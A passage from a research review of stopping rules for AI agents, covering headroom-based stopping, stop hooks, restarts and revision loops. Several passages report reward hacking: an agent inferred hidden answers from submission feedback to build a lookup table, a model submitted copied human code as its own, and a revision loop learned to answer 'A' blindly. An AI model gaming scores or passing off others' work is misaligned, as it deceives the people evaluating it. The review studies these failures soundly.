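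Runs with more overthinking solved fewer bugs, and reasoning models overthought more than other models. Harder bugs may cause both longer reasoning and more failures, so the correlation does not prove that overthinking caused the failures. Feng and colleagues offer more convincing evidence because they switched written reasoning on and off in the same model. Qwen3-32B diagnosed patients too early almost every time when written reasoning was on.

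A short run therefore doesn't always mean shallow thinking, because the agent may have thought for a long time about too little evidence. Such a run would look thorough if judged by the word or token count of its reasoning, and asking the agent to think harder could make the problem worse.

### When a low turn count is a warning

A low turn count is most worrying when a task has dependent steps, because they require a minimum number of turns. In the question about the university of a magazine's founder, the agent can't run the searches in parallel because it needs the first result to write the second query. If each page contains only one of the facts it needs, a run with a single search must have relied on a guess, the model's own knowledge or a stored lesson.

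Scattered evidence is a weaker warning sign. If the facts are in six tables, an agent that opens only two has probably missed something. But an agent could open all six in one turn, or find a document that summarizes them. In AgentEHR's showcase run, a single discharge summary named most of the patient's conditions.

Both signs matter more when no external check can reveal a mistake. If a coding agent fixes a bug in three turns and the fix passes a thorough set of tests, that is good evidence that three turns were enough. When a short run has no such check, the only evidence that the work is complete is the agent's own judgment, and models often judge their own wrong answers to be correct.

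Diagnosis in AgentEHR has all three features to some degree, so ReflecTool's early endings are worth investigating. It includes a dependent step, because the agent has to identify a condition before it can look up the official name. But 10 to 20 turns is not obviously below the minimum, since the showcase run needed only seven turns to read the patient's record. Comparing the parts of the record that ReflecTool opened with the parts that contained the diagnoses it missed would be more useful than counting turns.

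## Rules that decide when a run should end

A run should continue as long as another step is likely to be worth the resources it uses. Zheng and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically and tested several stopping rules on the AutoLab and FrontierSWE runs. Other researchers have built harnesses that block an agent's attempts to stop, or have changed how long agents work during training.

### When another step pays

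In the model, a run is a series of steps, and the agent may set a new best score at each one. A step costs a fixed number of points, which stands for the price of the agent's time. The expected value of taking one more step is

p × m − c

where p is the chance of a new best, m is the expected size of the improvement and c is the cost.

Zheng and colleagues assume that p never rises as the run ages or as its dry spell, the time since its last new best, lengthens. They also assume that m depends only on headroom and never shrinks as headroom grows. Both assumptions fit their results on AutoLab and FrontierSWE.

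Suppose each step has a 0.10 chance of finding a new best, a new best gains half the headroom on average, and each step carries a penalty of 1 point. With g points of headroom, the expected net gain from the next step is 0.10 × g/2 − 1, so the agent should stop when g is 20 or less. If several steps without a new best halve the chance to 0.05, the agent should stop when g is 40 or less.

| Headroom | Value of the next step after a recent improvement | Value of the next step after a dry spell | Best decision |
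|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | −0.25 | −0.63 | Stop |
| 30 points | +0.50 | −0.25 | Continue after a recent improvement; unclear after a dry spell |
| 50 points | +1.50 | +0.25 | Continue |

Zheng and colleagues proved that, outside the middle band, headroom alone determines whether the agent should stop. With 15 points of headroom, it should stop even if it has just improved, because no later step can be worth more than the next one. Its headroom can only shrink, and its chance of a new best is never higher than right after an improvement. With 50 points, the next step is worth taking even after the run of steps without improvement.

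When headroom is between 20 and 40 points, a dry spell can affect whether a run should continue. A stalled run with 30 points of headroom loses a quarter of a point on average by taking one more step. But an improvement of just 3 points would end the dry spell and leave 27 points of headroom, and the next step would then gain 0.35 points on average (0.10 × 13.5 − 1). Whether the chance of such later gains justifies the initial loss depends on how much improvements vary in size and how long the higher chance of improvement lasts.

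Most real decisions fell outside this band. Using estimates from other models' runs, Zheng and colleagues found that the length of the dry spell did not affect the decision at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

A common alternative is a patience rule, which ends a run after a set time without improvement. It stops a stalled run with 80 points of headroom just as soon as one with 15. In the example, stopping the second run is correct, but stopping the first gives up at least 1 point (0.05 × 40 − 1).

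The proof holds only if the run keeps its best score. Some of the research agents rewrote their only copy of a report, which can lower the score and increase the headroom again.

### Testing rules on recorded runs

AutoLab and FrontierSWE record scores throughout a run, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate what each run would have scored if a rule had ended it earlier. They simulated restarts with another recorded run of the same model on the same task. Suppose a run quit at 30% of its budget with a score of 60. A restart would have had the remaining 70% to use, so if the other run had a score of 68 after 70% of its budget, the restart would have scored 68.

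Restarting the agent whenever it quit raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, with the same declared budget. The restarts used additional agent time equal to 26% of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, scores rose by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that typically stopped earliest.

These gains depend on keeping the best result from all the attempts. When the harness returned the final state of the last attempt instead, restarting scored 7.7 and 8.6 points below a single run.

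Restarting after a period without improvement did much worse. At equal agent time, it never beat the best tuned alternatives, whether that period was 5% or 30% of the budget. Adding it to a harness that already restarted when the agent quit lowered scores by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A restart throws away the work in progress. On AutoLab, even after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement, continuing the run scored 6.2 points higher than spending the same time on a fresh one.

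Zheng and colleagues also tested a headroom rule, which works as follows:

1. At every 2.5% of the budget, the harness compares the run's best score with a reference, the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task.
2. It looks up how much other models' runs gained over the next 10% of the budget from a similar headroom and elapsed time.
3. If the expected gain is too small for the time it would take, the harness ends the run.
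4. If the agent quits first, the harness starts a fresh run with the remaining budget.

Given half of a task's budget on average, this rule scored 5.9 points higher than the best tuned alternatives on AutoLab and 5.4 points higher on FrontierSWE. The gains were similar (6.3 and 5.5) when the researchers chose the settings on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. A version that used the length of the dry spell instead of headroom gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points.

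The headroom rule helped most with models that kept working after their progress had slowed. On AutoLab it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 14.2 points, but it changed the scores of the three models that stopped earliest by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. The rule mainly saves time on unproductive runs, so for agents that stop too soon, the simpler rule of restarting the agent when it quits matters more.

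Zheng and colleagues could not use replay to compare a restart with making a stopped agent continue, because neither set of runs included agents that were made to continue. They also had to assume that a restarted agent would behave the same way with less time available, and they did not account for scoring submissions or setting up new runs.

### Tasks without a reference score

The headroom rule requires scores from other runs of the same task. Without them, a harness can measure headroom against the highest possible score and estimate gains from other tasks. This version gained 2.4 points on AutoLab. On FrontierSWE, where most scores are far below the maximum, it gained 0.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

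A new patient has no reference score, and no one can score the agent's diagnoses without knowing the right answer. Liao and colleagues could calculate F1 because the hospital had already recorded its diagnoses. A harness could compare the length of the agent's list with the average of 12 diagnoses in AgentEHR, but this would encourage the agent to pad the list. It would also make a run look far from finished when the patient has only three conditions.

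Open research questions have the same problem. The harness could instead track whether recent searches have found anything new. A series of empty searches suggests that the next one is less likely to find something, but it doesn't show how important the missing evidence would be. An unread scan report might change the diagnosis even if the last five searches found nothing.

### Harnesses that refuse a stop

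Another approach is a stop hook, code in the harness that rejects the agent's decision to finish and tells it to keep working.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested a mild version of this on 62 WebArena tasks, using an agent that ran on the small model Gemma 3 12B. When the agent said it had finished, the harness prompted it to pause and think again. The agent could then confirm its decision or take more actions. In one case, it had found the page showing a customer's address but had not made the change the user wanted. After the prompt, it noticed this and edited the address.

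Asking again raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%, a gain of about three tasks. This is direct evidence that the agent sometimes stopped too early, though the sample was small and the model is old. Making the agent think longer before each action, or choose among several proposed actions, improved success by less than 3% for a similar amount of computing. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the new information that further actions can reveal but further thought cannot.

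Repeated checks also sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and they lowered the success rate on some types of task, such as those using maps.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a stop hook for much longer runs in *Infrathon*. They gave six models 25 tasks on improving the software used to train and run AI models, with budgets of 12 or 24 hours. In three runs, agents that had declared their work complete went on to raise their scores by 24.8%, 14.0% and 7.3%. The 14.0% gain came from loading data in parallel with training.

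Hu and colleagues selected these three runs as examples, so the runs don't show how often refusing a stop helps. In 135 of the full set of 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the budget, although the median gain was only about 3% among runs that already had a positive score. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one. Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 on one task for nearly seven hours before reaching 8.58, so a patience rule could have ended that run too soon.

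All 150 runs used the stop hook, so there is no group of agents that were free to stop for comparison. The same is true of *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), whose harness also restarts agents after crashes. Its developers compared three ways to keep an agent working for 12 hours on 14 tasks:

- **Stop hook.** The agent continues in one session.
- **Goal.** The agent also writes down a goal at the start and marks it complete only after validating its work.
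- **Fresh agents.** The harness repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files, which reads and updates a progress note.

GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6, 43.1 and 43.4 points with these methods, so the choice of method made little difference to its average. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6, but some of its results come from a single run. The effect of the method varied widely between tasks. Compared with the plain stop hook, fresh agents raised GPT-5.5's score from 38.5 to 62.2 on one task and lowered it from 72.4 to 52.6 on another.

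### Continuing or starting again

If a harness has time left, it can let the agent build on its work or start over. *EdgeBench* compared these options with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. Keeping the files and feedback from earlier work helped more than five extra fresh starts.

Whether one long run beats several short ones depends on the task. Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four short ones for two models on six tasks, using the same total GPU time. The best short run reached 103% of the long run's score on tasks that involved improving a single computation, but only 77% on tasks that involved improving a complete system. Long runs should help most when later steps depend on earlier ones, which is probably more common in work on a complete system.

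These experiments compare long runs with short ones that had a fixed time limit. They don't show what to do when an agent has just declared itself finished. That agent may be biased toward its current answer. A fresh agent would not have that history but would have to repeat much of the work.

### What a refused stop can cost

Refusing to let an agent stop can turn a finished run into a loop like Gemma's long series of failed edits. A harness that accepts only success would make the agent use up its budget on a blocked task, such as those in ImpasseBench.

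*openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness for long coding tasks that could reduce this problem. After each attempt, an evaluator gives a verdict of continue, complete or blocked. The evaluator can use the agent's own report, an independent assessment or both. The run ends if the verdict is complete or blocked, or if the run reaches a separate limit on attempts, time or resources. Separate labels let researchers later distinguish a run that hit an obstacle from one that ran out of time.

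More time also gives an agent more chances to exploit the scoring system. While developing *EdgeBench*, the researchers found an agent that used the error reported for each submission to work out the hidden answers to a fluid dynamics task. After more than 400 submissions, it had a lookup table that earned a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used a real physical model scored 0.165. The researchers responded by changing or removing the affected tasks and limiting submissions and feedback.

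A rising score alone does not justify more time. Hu and colleagues had another model inspect each submission before scoring it. The inspecting model rejected one from Claude Opus 5.5, which had downloaded parts of an existing human solution and submitted them as its own.

Even genuine extra work may not be worth its cost. A user may pay for another day of work on software that will run on thousands of machines, but not for a slightly better answer to a routine question. The cost c in the stopping model makes this choice explicit. A stop hook that keeps the agent working until the deadline effectively sets c to zero.

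### Stopping a cycle of revisions

Agents that revise an answer in rounds need a rule for when to stop. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with 15 agents that use the same model but different instructions and tools. The agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and try again. Once the rounds end, the system takes a majority vote.

On 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, the agents' average accuracy rose from 21.1% in the first round to 28.7% in the second and 32.4% in the sixth. But the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 51.9% to 33.9%. As the agents moved towards agreement, they abandoned many correct answers that only a few of them had found.

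Chen and colleagues required at least two rounds and then, to avoid unnecessary ones, asked a language model whether the answers agreed well enough to stop. They instructed it to continue if it had any doubt. The table compares this method with two alternatives, using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Stopping rule | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two rounds, then a model's judgement | 32.3% | 87.9% | 96.7% |
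| Majority answer unchanged for two rounds | 32.4% | 87.7% | 96.7% |
| Five rounds every time | 32.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |

The rule that uses a model's judgement needed 49% as many model calls as the alternatives, counting the calls to the judge. Chen and colleagues' results show almost no difference in accuracy between this rule and the unchanged-majority rule, although they describe the latter as less accurate. The main advantage of the judge is therefore that it needs fewer model calls.

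Accuracy was lower when the judge could end the process after one round instead of the minimum of two, because the model was overconfident and sometimes stopped before a useful revision. A minimum is a crude rule, but it protects against very early stops without requiring the model to recognise its own mistakes.

Neither agreement nor a stable answer shows that the agents have enough evidence. Both rules could accept the magazine agent's guess from a single founding date if the agent repeated it in the next round. Liu's scheme, which requires evidence for each claim, would reject the guess if the task required both dates.

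An evidence rule works only if someone can list the requirements in advance. For AgentEHR, the harness could block the agent from finishing until it had looked up the official names and linked each diagnosis to an entry in the patient's record. This would have caught the 101-turn run that skipped the lookup, but it would not have shown which diagnoses were missing from the agent's list.

### When to stop evolving the agent

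The outer loop needs a stopping rule too. Developers often let it run for a fixed number of cycles or until the agent meets a target. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 54% of the runs with a three-cycle limit reached the limit, and the other 46% met the target. In 36% of all these runs, the first program met the target, so the results partly measure what the model could do without revision. A rule to end the loop if nothing changed for several cycles never took effect.

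*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) proposes a statistical test for deciding when to end a run. The paper applies it to systems that revise a prompt or a written set of skills and test each revision on a fixed set of tasks. In each cycle, the test compares the current version with the proposed one, task by task. Let X be 1 if the proposed version corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 if nothing changes. The developer chooses ε, the smallest average gain that would justify another cycle. The main experiments used ε = 0.01.

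The test keeps a running total W, which starts at 1. For every task, it multiplies W by

1 + λ(ε − X)

where λ sets how much each result counts. A spoiled answer raises W and a fixed one lowers it, so a high total is evidence that revisions no longer help enough. The loop stops when W reaches 20.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and a revision fixes 6 answers, spoils 10 and leaves 184 unchanged. The total is then multiplied by

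0.802⁶ × 1.202¹⁰ × 1.002¹⁸⁴ ≈ 2.4

Three such cycles in a row would bring W to about 14, and a fourth would take it to about 34 and stop the loop.

Useful early revisions could push the total so low that a later stall would take a long time to detect. To prevent this, the test starts a new total in every cycle and uses the largest. The cycle where that total began is also an estimate of when useful progress ended, and the system returns the version from just before it. The table shows the results with DeepSeek V4 Flash and SkillOpt, a system that revises a document of written skills.

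| Tasks | Stopped after | Tokens saved | Accuracy of returned version | Accuracy after all cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 cycles | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 cycles | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 cycles | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The accuracy figures come from tasks the system had not used to choose revisions. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the OfficeQA test was too small to rule out a loss of almost 9 percentage points.

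The test worked as intended in two further cases. On SpreadsheetBench, where the agent kept improving, it did not stop the loop in 16 cycles. On LiveMath, it stopped the loop after 8. In a longer run, the system accepted a revision in cycle 16 that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was the correct option unusually often. The test did not detect this trick, but stopping after 8 cycles avoided it.

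The guarantee against stopping too early is fairly weak. If every revision remains worthwhile, the average wait before a false alarm is at least 20 cycles. Two of the experiments allowed 40 cycles, so a false alarm before that limit would be quite possible.

The test by Yin and colleagues also measures only whether answers are correct. If an agent such as ReflecTool learned from its stored examples to finish after a few turns, and all the test tasks were easy, its accuracy would not fall. Developers would notice the early stopping only if they included tasks that require long runs.

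### Changing run length during training

External rules don't change when the model tends to stop on its own. Training can change this, but simply giving an agent more turns may teach it to waste them. Shen and colleagues warn that a web agent can learn to click links at random without getting closer to its goal.

Their method, TTI, therefore starts with a low turn limit and gradually raises it. The agent first learns to complete tasks efficiently, then gets more turns to explore. Training on more than 100,000 practice tasks raised the success rate of Gemma 3 12B by 8% on WebArena and 9% on WebVoyager, another set of web tasks. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they include the effects of training in general as well as those of the longer limit.

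The trained agents started new searches or went back to earlier pages on complex tasks, and took direct routes on simpler ones. Adapting to the task is more useful than a general tendency to keep going, which would lengthen the simple runs too.

The reward also affects what an agent learns about stopping. If the agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, a run that completes nine of ten necessary steps earns no more than a run that gives up after one. *RetroAgent* (2026) describes a training method that reviews each run afterward, adds a numerical reward for partial progress, and writes lessons for later runs.

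With this method, agents succeeded on 78.9% of shopping tasks in WebShop, and on 82.3% when training also improved the model's ability to reflect. EvolveR, a system that gives the agent records of earlier runs as examples, succeeded on 17.6%. These success rates do not show whether the agents learned to work longer, and partial rewards could instead teach an agent to quit early if it can collect most of them before finishing the task.

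Some training runs should be shorter. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) examines tasks in which an agent must gather information over several turns. An agent that misunderstands the situation early on can get trapped, basing each new action on the same mistaken belief. A method called T3 ends training runs when this happens. Across five tasks and several training algorithms, T3 made training more stable and improved the agents' final performance.

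Suppose a drug is causing a patient's fever, but an agent becomes convinced that the cause is an infection and spends 30 turns looking for its source. Those turns contain little that the agent should learn to repeat. If it guesses the right diagnosis at the end, a reward for the whole run would reinforce them. Ending the run once the agent became convinced of the infection would keep most of those turns out of the training data.
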